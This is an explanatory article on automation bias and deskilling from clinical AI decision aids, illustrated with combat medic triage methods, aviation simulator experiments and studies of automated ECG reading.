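# Automation bias and deskilling from clinical AI, and how combat medics can keep their triage skills

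## What does a combat medic decide in triage, and where does AI come in?

Triage is sorting casualties by urgency when there are too many to treat at once. On a battlefield, the first person to do it is often a combat medic, an enlisted soldier with about four months of medical training. Military planners want to give medics AI decision aids, software that takes in vital signs or video and recommends who needs care first. Hospitals have used various decision aids for decades, and researchers there worry about two effects. Clinicians sometimes follow wrong advice (automation bias), and they may perform worse without the aid after using it routinely (deskilling). Both concerns apply to medics, but deskilling is especially serious for them because a battery or radio link can fail during an attack, and they would then have to triage without the aid.

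### Who combat medics are

About 30,000 soldiers across all components of the US Army are combat medic specialists. Navy hospital corpsmen do the same work for the Marines. The Army's initial course lasts 664 hours over 16 weeks and 3 days and takes up to 6,300 students a year, according to *Combat Medic Specialist Training*, the course page of the armed forces' Medical Education and Training Campus (METC) in San Antonio. The first six weeks follow the civilian curriculum for emergency medical technicians. Triage is one of many topics in the remaining weeks, along with battlefield interventions, limited primary care, chemical and nuclear casualties, and evacuation. The course ends with a field exercise that includes 72 hours of continuous simulated combat.

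Most medics then get little chance to practice triage on real people. Lerner, Schwartz and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Mass Casualty Triage* that even civilian ambulance crews in the United States rarely make mass-casualty decisions outside drills. *Defense Health Care* (2026), a report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a longstanding concern that military hospitals treat too few critical injuries to keep combat medics, surgeons and others ready for war. In December 2025, the Defense Department had twelve trauma centers, only one of them at Level I, the highest grade. GAO had concluded in 2021 that the services lacked reasonable assurance that all their enlisted medical personnel were ready to deploy. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) calls the loss of wartime skills among military health personnel between deployments the "peacetime effect."

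Reservists get even less hands-on practice. Hernandez (2026), in *Army Reserve Soldiers revalidate combat medic skills in ad hoc course*, quotes the sergeant in charge of a refresher course that medics take every two years, who says it is "basically the only time" most reservists get that kind of hands-on training. The course uses mannequins. *A hybrid simulator model for the control of catastrophic external junctional haemorrhage*, a 2016 paper on training devices, warns that without dedicated programs most medics would enter combat never having seen or treated a real traumatic injury. These expert judgments and audit findings all suggest that medics get too little practice with real casualties, but none of them counts how many a medic sorts in a peacetime year.

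### The categories and the quick checks

Military triage has traditionally sorted living casualties into four categories, with the dead as a fifth group. *Immediate* casualties need treatment first. *Delayed* casualties have serious injuries but can wait about six to eight hours, according to the military definition that Lerner and colleagues reproduce. *Minimal* casualties would very probably survive without further care. *Expectant* casualties show signs of impending death, or would need so much treatment that others would die for lack of it.

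A medic with many wounded cannot examine any of them fully, so the usual methods rely on a few checks that take seconds. Most of these replace better measurements that take too long. Low blood pressure is a well-supported sign that an injured person needs a trauma center, but a medic can't quickly measure it in thirty people, so he or she feels for a pulse at the wrist. An alternative is capillary refill, the time color takes to return to a fingertip after a squeeze, but it is useless in the dark and unreliable on a cold casualty, and some methods have dropped it. Hospitals assess consciousness with the Glasgow coma score, which ambulance crews find cumbersome and may get wrong. Lerner and colleagues cite two large studies of trauma patients in which a far simpler test, whether the person can follow a command, was enough to identify those who needed immediate help.

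Walking is the crudest check, but it is informative. Someone who gets up and moves when told to has enough blood reaching the brain, probably has a wrist pulse, and can follow a command.

### One method in full: SALT

SALT stands for sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, treatment and/or transport. A US committee that included Lerner and colleagues reviewed nine existing triage methods, judged that none had enough evidence to serve as a national standard, and combined their best parts to create SALT.

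Triage begins with a sort by voice. The medic tells anyone who can walk to go to a particular spot, then asks the rest to wave. *SALT Mass Casualty Triage*, a one-page flowchart from Mayo Clinic, puts those who lie still first for individual assessment, those who wave second, and those who walk third. Anyone with obvious uncontrolled bleeding also goes into the first group, because a person bleeding from an artery may be able to wave but then die while waiting. Walkers are not automatically classed as "minimal". Critics of earlier methods had noted that some people can walk despite serious injuries.

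The medic then goes to each casualty in turn and, before choosing a category, gives any quick lifesaving treatment that training and supplies allow. The flowchart in the University of Rochester Medical Center's *SALT Triage* lists four such treatments: control major bleeding, open the airway (and consider two rescue breaths for a child), release trapped air from the chest, and inject antidotes. The medic then works through a short series of questions.

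1. Is the casualty breathing? If not, the category is dead.
2. Does the casualty obey commands or move purposefully, have a pulse at the wrist or another peripheral point, breathe without distress, and have any major bleeding under control? If the answer to all four is yes, the category is minimal for someone with only minor injuries and delayed for everyone else.
3. If any of the four answers is no, is the casualty likely to survive given current resources? Yes means immediate, no means expectant.

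In a hypothetical case, a mortar fragment has opened a rifleman's thigh. He cannot walk but raises an arm when the medic calls, which would put him second in line for assessment. Because blood is soaking through his trousers, the medic goes to him first and tightens a tourniquet until the bleeding stops. The rifleman is breathing without distress and squeezes the medic's hand when asked, but he has no pulse at his wrist. That one failed check is enough for the medic to have to judge whether he is likely to survive with the resources available. If a helicopter with blood on board is half an hour away, he is likely to survive, and the medic classes him as immediate. If there are forty other casualties and no aircraft will fly before dawn, the medic might reasonably class him as expectant.

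The man's physical condition is the same in both answers. The decision depends on how much help is available for everyone who needs it, which a sensor on his chest cannot measure.

His triage category can change. If the helicopter crew gives him blood and his wrist pulse returns, all four answers are now yes and his injury is not minor, so he moves down to delayed. If the tourniquet slips, he moves back up. The *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* (2025) describes triage as a continuous process for this reason, and makes the most experienced provider present the triage officer.

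### How TCCC orders the work

Tactical Combat Casualty Care, or TCCC, is the set of guidelines and courses for treating casualties at or near the point of wounding. Army medics finish their initial course with the third tier of TCCC qualification, according to Joint Base San Antonio. A standing committee, CoTCCC, updates the guidelines. The current edition, *Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC) Guidelines* (2026), is dated 1 May and divides care into three phases.

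In the first phase, while the shooting continues, the medic returns fire, gets casualties to cover, and gives almost no treatment beyond tourniquets for dangerously bleeding limbs. Even the airway generally waits. The second phase, tactical field care, starts once there is some security. Triage comes early, straight after setting a perimeter, and treatment then follows a sequence known as MARCH: massive hemorrhage, airway, respiration, circulation, then hypothermia and head injury. The third phase repeats most of this aboard the evacuation vehicle or aircraft. On the battlefield, medics should not attempt CPR on a blast or gunshot victim who has no pulse, no breathing and no other sign of life, although for a torso wound they should first release any trapped air from both sides of the chest.

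TCCC has also moved away from the four categories. In CoTCCC's *Supplement A (Triage in TCCC) to TCCC Guidelines*, the medic makes two passes. On the first, the medic separates urgent casualties, who are dying and need immediate intervention, from nonurgent ones, and treats the urgent ones on the spot. On the second, slower pass, the medic sorts everyone into urgent, priority and routine, the terms that the evacuation system already uses. "Routine" covers both the lightly wounded and the expectant, since neither group needs the next helicopter. The rifleman with the tourniquet would be urgent on the first pass. On the second, he would stay urgent if he needed blood or surgery at once, and drop to priority if surgery could wait.

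The committee changed its approach because of how responders triage in practice. *Triage in Action* (2025), the review behind the new approach, examined recent military mass-casualty events and found that in 93% of them responders did not use the formal tools, with their colored tags and five-way algorithms. Instead, they sorted casualties into something like urgent and nonurgent. If experienced responders mostly sort by judgment, an AI aid might erode that judgment even in a medic who can still recite a flowchart. The finding also suggests that medics may not use an aid that slows them down.

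### Two ways to get it wrong

Under-triage means placing a casualty in too low a category of urgency, and over-triage means placing one too high. An under-triaged casualty who needs a tourniquet or a surgeon gets one later, perhaps too late. Over-triage is mostly harmless with a single patient, but with forty, each casualty wrongly marked urgent takes up medics' time, blood and evacuation seats that someone else needed. Lerner and colleagues cite a synthesis of the evidence by Frykberg, who found a nearly linear relation between over-triage and poor outcomes in mass-casualty incidents.

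In real events, responders err heavily on the side of caution. After a 2002 train crash in the United States, researchers compared the categories responders had assigned to 132 patients with the patients' outcomes. The responders used START, an older method that labels a casualty immediate for breathing faster than 30 times a minute, slow capillary refill or failure to follow commands. They sorted 64 patients correctly, over-triaged 65 and under-triaged 3.

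The choice of triage method affects both under-triage and false alarms. In another study that Lerner and colleagues review, Garner and colleagues applied three methods retrospectively to 1,144 trauma patients. START identified 85% of the critically injured, while the British-style Triage Sieve identified only 45% and would have under-triaged the rest. The third method, CareFlite, identified 82% and raised fewer false alarms than either. But when other researchers tried CareFlite on injured children in South Africa, using a different definition of severe injury, it identified 48%. A triage method's measured accuracy may not hold for other patients or other definitions of severe injury, whether a flowchart or a neural network assigns the category.

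Lerner and colleagues found no accepted measure of whether a mass-casualty triage decision was correct. Severity scores, later surgery and expert opinion can all disagree, and none of them includes how many helicopters were available. Anyone who wants to train an AI on triage, or show that a medic was wrong to overrule it, must first choose one of these standards.

### What AI would add

Computers were used in triage before the current wave of AI. The Sacco Triage Method, a proprietary system that existed by 2008, calculates a score from a casualty's breathing rate, pulse rate and motor response, then ranks patients for transport using that score and the available resources. Its creators compared it with START in simulations and reported better expected survival. But the same panel of experts supplied the judgments used to build and test it. It also took about 45 seconds per patient, compared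 with 30 for START, which would add about ten minutes when triaging forty casualties.

Current proposals go further. Donham (2023), an Army lieutenant colonel, argues in his prize essay *It's Not Just About the Algorithm* that point-of-injury triage should be the first priority for military medical AI because of the scale of expected casualties. Planners expect an Army corps of 90,000 soldiers to take about 50,000 casualties in eight days of large-scale combat, and the corps' own medical brigade has around 350 hospital beds. The essay describes several kinds of AI aid for triage.

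One proposed tool is a wearable sensor that would continuously record heart rate and similar signals, so that software could compare an injured soldier's readings with that soldier's healthy baseline and estimate risk. The Defense Department was developing such a system when Donham wrote, though mainly to track fitness and prevent injuries. Another is remote assessment from video and sound. Donham reasons that because clinicians can triage fairly well from a patient's appearance, an algorithm could probably learn to do it from short recordings. A third is decision support on a handheld device. A soldier would film several casualties, and the device would combine the film with their wearable data to show who can return to duty, who needs evacuation and where to send them. Donham also wants software that chooses evacuation vehicles and predicts resupply. He adds that users should be able to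 adjust how much risk the algorithm accepts, so that a commander short of troops could keep more of the wounded in the fight. The algorithm could therefore give different advice for the same casualty depending on that setting.

Medics do not seem to carry AI triage aids yet. The clearest evidence is CoTCCC's May 2026 guidelines, which include none. They tell medics to start electronic monitoring "if indicated and if monitoring equipment is available", and to use pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen, along with sensors for exhaled carbon dioxide. These devices display numbers, and the medic does the sorting. AI decision support is still a proposal in the recent literature too. In *Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems in Resource-Limited Environments to Save Lives*, Umlauf, Remley and colleagues (2025) write that such systems "may represent the next phase" and call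 for urgent research, partly in the hope of sparing medics the lasting psychological harm of deciding alone who goes untreated. Researchers have given medics AI advice in experiments, but that is still some way from issuing it to them as equipment.

One obstacle to using AI in triage is the small amount of military trauma data. Donham puts fifteen years of the military's trauma registry at 0.017 gigabytes, compared with 150 gigabytes for a standard collection of images that researchers use to train image classifiers. Sensor errors are another obstacle. CoTCCC cautions that pulse oximeters can mislead when a casualty is in shock or very cold. A risk score that relied on them would be least reliable for some of the casualties in most danger.

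### Four terms that are easy to confuse

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the evidence warrants. While an automated aid is running, this bias causes commission errors, in which the user acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which the user misses a problem because the aid did not flag it.

The other three terms concern unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task with the aid switched off. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice while a machine does the task. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire the skill because a machine did the task during training. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, call something very close to this "upskilling inhibition". Skill decay is decline over a period without practice, whatever the reason. Natali and colleagues treat it as a synonym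 for deskilling, but the broader meaning is worth keeping for medics because most of them go long periods without practice for reasons unrelated to machines.

Suppose a tablet labels a casualty with internal bleeding "delayed". The medic feels a faint, racing pulse but trusts the tablet and moves on. This is automation bias, and acting on the wrong label is a commission error. Now suppose three medics each misjudge a casualty without a tablet's help. The first used to sort well but has relied on a tablet for two years, which is an example of deskilling. The second trained with a tablet from the first week and never learned to sort without one, which is called never-skilling. The third has never had a tablet but last practiced triage eighteen months ago, so the cause is skill decay.

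These mistakes can have the same effect on the casualty, but they need different remedies, and telling them apart requires a comparison. If medics score poorly with their tablets off, their unit can't attribute the scores to the tablets without knowing how the same medics scored before using them and how medics without tablets scored over the same period. Such comparisons are scarce even in hospitals. Natali and colleagues found 22 papers that directly addressed deskilling from medical AI, most of them interviews, reviews or opinion pieces, and concluded that systematic evidence on how, when and for whom it occurs is still lacking.

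## Why do trained people follow wrong advice from a machine?

Trained people follow wrong advice from a machine mainly because the advice is usually right, so they stop checking the evidence themselves. Seeing an answer on a screen also shifts their own estimate toward it, and some users come to feel that the task is the machine's responsibility. Psychologists first studied these effects in flight simulators. Their findings help explain why a medic who knows how to feel for a pulse might not do so when a tablet already lists the casualty as "delayed".

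### The flight-deck experiments

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, had flight crews deal with a damaged engine in a simulator. Automated cues pointed to one engine and the ordinary gauges pointed to the other. According to an essay by Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, for West Point's Modern War Institute, crews with the electronic checklist followed wrong cues more often than crews with a paper one, and they talked less with each other before acting. The automation had therefore weakened a second safeguard, which is a colleague checking that the crew has identified the right engine.

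Nearly all of the airline pilots in one simulator study shut down an engine because of a false fire warning, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of a real fire, so the pilots knew how to catch the error. *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes this kind of mistake as a shortcut in which people rely on the automated cue instead of looking for information and thinking about it.

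The most useful numbers come from *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five experiments with students. In one experiment, 80 students flew a simplified cockpit simulation on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges and map never did. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

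Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, so general inattention can't explain the omission errors. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100 to the unaided group's 83.68, because the prompts helped on the other 88 events.

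### Failing to look

The students may have pressed the wrong buttons because they didn't look at the gauges, or because they looked and believed the aid anyway. Skitka tested this with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined an airliner where there was a bang and smoke, a computer message reported that engine 1 was on fire, and the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Across 18 versions of the problem, the students read how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down.

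On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01. Scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor averaged −0.01 and 0.04. Students who could plainly see both kinds of evidence showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mostly because people act before checking. A written scenario removes much of what makes a cockpit difficult, and nobody on a battlefield knows that a sensor is exactly 80% reliable. Still, the result suggests that a triage aid would be safer if it displayed the pulse and breathing rate as prominently as the recommended category.

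In the car and reactor scenarios, students also tended to follow whichever source recommended doing something, especially when acting was safe or doing nothing was dangerous. If medics share this tendency, they may accept a false "immediate" more readily than a false "delayed", which would lead to over-triage.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explained automation bias as a problem of attention and linked it to complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention. An operator who can't watch everything will usually neglect the automated task. If nothing bad happens, the operator has less reason to check next time, so even a careful person can gradually become careless over a long run of correct advice. Noticing a failure can reverse this.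 Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices.

Mass-casualty triage has all of these conditions. The medic treats one person while others wait, and may never learn whether a casualty who left on a helicopter was in the right category. If nobody discovers that a label was wrong, the error can't prompt the medic to start checking again.

Some evidence suggests that practice without the machine can restore vigilance. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which reports a computer simulation of operators' behavior, treats it as well established that intermittently returning control to the operator can prevent complacency. Periodic manual triage drills rely on a similar idea, although a drill every few months is much less frequent than handing back control during a task.

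People can follow a machine's bad advice even when they underestimate the machine. Skitka's students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Those who thought it gave bad instructions more often made fewer errors (Skitka's prose describes this relationship the other way round, but the correlations are negative). Telling medics that an aid is imperfect may therefore help a little, but they can believe the warning and still not check.

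### Leaving responsibility to the machine

Skitka also asked the students whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the monitoring tasks. Those who agreed more strongly made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and a higher one for commission errors. Feeling less responsible may not have caused the errors, since a student who had stopped checking might afterwards describe the task as the aid's job.

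In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 pairs working as pilot and copilot made as many omission and commission errors as 48 students working alone. The copilots also had to do multiplication problems, so they could not always watch the gauges, but a second medic at a casualty collection point would be busy too.

The researchers also tested some simple remedies in that experiment. A "Verify" prompt beside each instruction made no difference. Students told that they *could* check the aid followed 3.84 of six wrong instructions on average, and students told that they *must* check followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. A third group, who were taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the others, but their omission errors did not fall. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot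 prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with that, because even the third group followed more than two of the six wrong instructions on average.

Holding people accountable for their decisions has not reliably prevented automation bias either. In a 1998 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, accountability had no significant effect on pilots' performance. Hay worries that military career incentives could worsen the bias, since a commander who wrongly overrules an AI may look reckless, while one who follows it can argue that he or she used the best tool available. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, examines causes in organizations and technical design as well as in users. A medic's unit could unintentionally encourage medics to follow the AI, for instance by reviewing every decision to override it but never a decision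 to accept its advice.

### Anchoring and time pressure

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. It can affect even people who check the evidence. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied anchoring in 28 people who work in pathology, including 25 pathologists. Just over half of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience.

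The participants estimated the percentage of tumor cells in images of stained tissue. Laboratories need this estimate because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumor. Each person judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. A 10-second countdown ran on half the images in each round. The AI's estimates, including its errors, came from a working model that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial mistakes on the rest.

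The AI improved the estimates on average. Without the countdown, the typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7, and with the countdown it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. But Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. Of 560 aided estimates, 38 went from right to wrong in line with wrong AI advice, slightly more than the 29 that went from wrong to right in line with correct advice.

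Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, based on 38 harmful switches in 560 estimates. The rate would be higher if they had counted only the cases in which such an error was possible, since the 560 estimates include all those where the AI was right. However, the AI round always came second, and nobody judged the images twice without AI. People often give a different answer when they repeat a difficult estimate, so some of the 38 switches may have had nothing to do with the advice, which would make 7% too high.

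To measure anchoring, the researchers calculated how far each person moved toward the AI:

weight on AI advice = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

Here I is the person's initial estimate, A is the AI's estimate and F is the person's final estimate. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its estimate. If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI shows 40%, and the pathologist ends at 30%, the weight is 0.5. The average weight was 0.51. People gave the AI's estimate less weight when it was worse than their own, but they still gave it some.

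The countdown raised the weight on AI advice from 0.48 to 0.54, a small but statistically significant increase. The number of harmful switches was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 each. The errors in those cases averaged 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but individual errors varied so widely that a gap of this size between two groups of 19 could easily be chance. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that hurried people rely somewhat more on advice, but only weak evidence that their mistakes become worse.

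More experienced participants gave the AI less weight, which is a concern for medics because they get little practice on real casualties. Confidence was a poor safeguard, since participants felt surer of their answers with the AI than without it, and those who felt surest while using it tended to give it more weight.

Ten seconds per image is mild pressure compared with triage under fire. Rosbach and colleagues review earlier studies whose results conflict on whether time pressure increases reliance on automation. Hay writes that nobody yet knows how automation bias will appear in Army units under combat stress, and calls for experiments at the Army's combat training centers. Hiding the advice until the medic has entered a judgment might reduce anchoring.

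### Why following advice is often sensible

A medic who follows wrong advice from a usually reliable aid is not necessarily biased. Suppose an aid chooses the right category for 85% of casualties and a medic working alone does so for 75%. If the medic cannot tell which recommendations are wrong, the best policy is to accept all of them, even though this will sometimes lead to a terrible mistake.

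For this reason, researchers can't detect automation bias from an overall score. They have to compare how people do when the advice is wrong with how people do on the same cases without advice. Skitka's silent events allowed this comparison. Wrong advice is rare when an aid is good. A test of 20 casualties with an 85% accurate aid would include only about three wrong recommendations, so researchers may have to plant wrong advice, as one team did with mammograms.

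The overall effect of an aid depends on how often it is right and how people respond in each case. Let *a* be the aid's accuracy, *c* the user's accuracy when the advice is right, and *w* the user's accuracy when it is wrong. Aided accuracy, *T*, is then:

T = a·c + (1 − a)·w

If *u* is the user's unaided accuracy, the aid helps only when *T* is greater than *u*. Assuming that *c* is greater than *w*, this rearranges to:

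a > (u − w) / (c − w)

Take an invented medic who chooses the right category for 75% of casualties alone, 92% with right advice and 40% with wrong advice. The break-even point is (75 − 40) / (92 − 40), or about 67%. An aid that is right less often than that would make this medic worse. With an aid that is right 85% of the time, aided accuracy is 0.85 × 92% + 0.15 × 40%, or about 84%. For 100 casualties, the calculation looks like this:

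| | Casualties | Correct without aid | Correct with aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 85 | 63.75 | 78.2 |
| Advice is wrong | 15 | 11.25 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 84.2 |

The aid adds about 14 correct decisions and removes about five, so the medic is clearly better off with it, despite clear automation bias. This medic would score slightly higher, at 85%, by always following the aid's advice. A unit that judged medics only by their total score would therefore reward them for doing this.

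According to research summarized in slides on a NASA training site, more automation can bring greater benefit when a system works and greater trouble when it fails. In the formula, that would mean a higher *c* and a lower *w*. If *c* rose to 95% and *w* fell to 20%, the invented medic would need an aid that was right about 73% of the time to break even.

### When the advice is wrong on easier or harder cases

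The break-even formula's most doubtful assumption is that cases with right advice and cases with wrong advice are equally hard for an unaided person. An aid might fail on confusing injuries that the medic would also misjudge. It might also fail on easy cases, for example when a cold finger spoils a sensor reading from someone who is plainly awake and talking.

The assumption failed in Skitka's experiment, where the aid made its mistakes on events that people handled almost perfectly alone. Based on her totals, unaided students responded correctly to about 99% of the events the aid got wrong and about 82% of those it got right. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which counted any response to a silent event as noticing it.

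With unequal cases, the calculation needs separate unaided accuracies. Call them *u₁* for cases with right advice and *u₂* for cases with wrong advice. The aid then helps when:

a·(c − u₁) > (1 − a)·(u₂ − w)

In Skitka's data, *c* was about 94% and *w* about 47%. The break-even accuracy is about 77% by the simple formula and about 80% by the version with separate accuracies. The aid was right on 88% of events, so it helped by either calculation.

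The difference can be much larger. Suppose the invented medic still gets 75% right overall without the aid, but only 50% of the cases where the aid is wrong. The break-even point then falls from 67% to about 44%. If the medic instead gets 95% of those cases right alone, the break-even point rises to about 73%. This matters when someone uses the formula to predict what a better or worse aid would do. It doesn't change the comparison between 84% and 75%, provided both figures come from the same mix of casualties. The prediction also assumes that *c* and *w* stay fixed, although people might check an unreliable aid more often.

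### What deskilling adds to the calculation

Suppose the hypothetical medic uses the aid for a year and unaided accuracy falls from 75% to 69%. The medic still scores 84% with the aid on, but without it gets six more casualties wrong in every 100 than a year earlier.

If the aid is available for a share *p* of casualties, average accuracy is 84.2*p* + 69(1 − *p*). This equals the original 75% when *p* is 6 / 15.2, so the aid must work for about 39% of casualties for the medic to be as accurate as before it arrived.

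That figure holds only if the medic still catches wrong advice as often as before. This is optimistic, because noticing a wrong label takes the same skill that has declined. If the medic's accuracy when the advice is wrong also fell, from 40% to 30%, aided accuracy would drop to about 83% and the aid would have to be available for about 44% of casualties.

The calculation also treats under-triage and over-triage as equally serious, and it assumes that the aid fails at random, although the attack that causes the casualties may also disable the aid. An aid could work for 90% of the casualties a medic sees in a year, well above the break-even point, and still be unavailable on the day the medic has the most people to triage.

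## What has half a century of automated ECG reading shown?

Experiments since the 1990s have repeatedly found that doctors read ECGs more accurately when a machine gives them the right diagnosis and less accurately when it gives them a wrong one. Wrong machine readings have also led to wrong treatment in ordinary clinics. There is much less evidence on deskilling. Machines have printed diagnoses on ECGs for decades, yet no study appears to have measured whether doctors who rely on those diagnoses become worse at reading ECGs without them.

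### How the machine reads an ECG

An electrocardiogram, or ECG, records the heart's electrical activity. Ten electrodes on the skin produce 12 views of the heart, called leads, which show each heartbeat as a series of waves. The timing and shape of the waves can reveal an abnormal rhythm, a fault in the heart's electrical wiring, or a heart attack. Conventional software measures the waves and applies rules that cardiologists and engineers wrote. For example, if the signal takes more than 200 milliseconds to pass from the upper chambers to the lower ones, the machine prints "first-degree heart block" on the same page as the tracing.

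Researchers at a veterans' hospital in Washington, DC, began automating ECG reading in 1957, according to *Automated ECG Interpretation* (2021), a history of the field. Glasgow Royal Infirmary had a computer reading ECGs routinely by about 1971, and the Glasgow program went on sale in the early 1980s. Most ECG machines sold today offer a diagnosis.

### Residents with right, wrong and no advice

In 1995, Hillson and colleagues gave primary care doctors simulated cases with and without the machine's ECG reading. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the results. The printed readings made the doctors more accurate and 25% faster. But two of the ECGs came with a wrong rhythm diagnosis, and only 24% of the doctors corrected one and 10% the other. Some of the doctors might have made the same mistakes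 without the machine.

Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti tested for this in a randomized trial in 2003. They gave 30 residents, who are doctors in specialty training, 23 ECGs split into two equally difficult sets. One group read set A alone and set B with the machine's diagnosis, and the other group did the reverse. Lindow and colleagues report that correct advice raised the residents' accuracy from 53% to 68%. On the ECGs that the machine had misread, accuracy was 57% without its advice and 48% with it.

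The trial was small, so the nine-point drop from wrong advice is only a rough estimate. Correct advice added 15 points. If the estimate of the drop is close, the break-even formula for unequal cases gives a surprisingly low threshold of about 38%, and a machine that was right on more ECGs than that would have improved the residents' overall accuracy. As in the earlier examples, the calculation counts every error equally.

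### A wrong reading that changed the treatment

Advice can also affect what doctors do without affecting what they say they see. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) gave 105 residents a short case description and one ECG. Each resident took a handout from a concealed stack. Some handouts included a false machine reading of acute ischemia (a shortage of blood to part of the heart muscle), and the others included none.

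The two groups interpreted the ECG similarly. But 30% of residents with the false reading recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of those without the false reading. Among residents who themselves read the ECG as showing ischemia, the figures were 54% and 25%. Perhaps a matching computer reading made them confident enough to recommend an invasive procedure, although the experiment did not test that explanation.

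One ECG is a narrow basis for a general claim, and a study of this size could have missed a modest effect on the readings, but the difference in treatment was large. Southern and Arnsten concluded that studies that record only the doctor's interpretation will underestimate the effect of wrong advice. A test of medics that recorded only triage categories could underestimate it too. Two medics might both label a casualty "delayed", but the one whose tablet showed a high risk score might still give that casualty the last unit of blood.

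### The Brno experiment

*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (Novotny, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger experiment in Brno, in the Czech Republic. Thirty junior doctors, half training in cardiology and half in other specialties, read the same 100 ECGs three times, with four weeks between rounds, for a total of 9,000 readings. In one round they had no advice. In another, each ECG came with one proposed diagnosis, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong half the time. In the last round, each ECG came with four proposals, one of them right.

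Cardiology trainees and other trainee doctors both accepted nearly 90% of the correct proposals. The cardiology trainees also accepted 31% of the wrong ones and the other trainees 42%, though this difference could be due to chance.

Bond and colleagues (2018), in *Automation bias in medicine*, analyzed the same readings and reported that wrong advice lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points among cardiology trainees and 59 among the others. A conference talk on the data, *Automation Bias and Interpreter Uncertainty when Reading 12-lead Electrocardiograms*, reported that the cardiology trainees' accuracy was 85% with right advice and 42% with wrong advice, while the others' was 86% and 27%. Each drop therefore combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice, so it isn't directly comparable to the nine-point drop in the 2003 trial.

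Novotny and colleagues' statistical model allows an estimate of the harm from wrong advice alone. In the model, the odds of a correct reading were 1.40 times as high with no advice as with wrong advice. Accuracy with wrong advice averaged 34.5% across the two groups, which is odds of 0.53. Multiplying by 1.40 gives odds of 0.74, or an unaided accuracy of about 42.5%. On this estimate, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points, close to the result of the 2003 trial.

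| | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 trial, ECGs the machine read correctly | 53% | 68% | – |
| 2003 trial, ECGs the machine misread | 57% | – | 48% |
| Brno, average of both groups | about 42.5% (estimate) | 85.6% | 34.5% |

The loss of accuracy was modest even though the doctors accepted about a third of the wrong proposals, probably because they misread most of the ECGs anyway. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with another doesn't lower a doctor's score. Wrong advice may reduce medics' accuracy more, because triage has only a few categories. A medic is therefore more likely to be right unaided, and wrong advice is more likely to replace a correct decision.

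Both groups were most accurate overall when they had four proposals. Novotny and colleagues suggest that several options reduce anchoring and make doctors think more carefully. The experiment can't establish this, because the four-proposal round always came last, when the doctors had already seen every ECG twice. The four proposals also always included the right answer, while the single proposal was wrong half the time.

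A real machine's single proposal would usually be right more often than that. In the same model, accuracy with four proposals is about 70%. On the Brno figures, a single proposal would match that if it were right about 70% of the time, and do better if it were right more often. Four proposals may still be worth testing, perhaps alongside designs such as the interactive system in *A decision support system and rule-based algorithm to augment the human interpretation* (Cairns, Bond and colleagues, 2017), in which the reader annotates the ECG first.

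Confidence did little to protect readers from wrong advice. When cardiology trainees read an ECG correctly, they rated their confidence at 8.4 out of 10 if the advice was right and 7.8 if it was wrong, so they seemed to notice some conflict. But the correlation between confidence and accuracy was only about 0.2, and Bond and colleagues found that wrong advice weakened it further.

### Right advice that doctors ignore

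Doctors sometimes reject good advice too. Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me or Show Me*, gave 23 physicians in Würzburg, Germany, a printed diagnosis that was always right, and told them it came from a very good but imperfect algorithm. Their accuracy rose from 56% without help to 80%, though copying the diagnosis would have given them 100%. The researchers suggest that some physicians may have rejected the diagnosis because they could not find the evidence for it in the tracing. Checking for that evidence is sensible when the machine can be wrong, but physicians need enough skill to find it when it is there.

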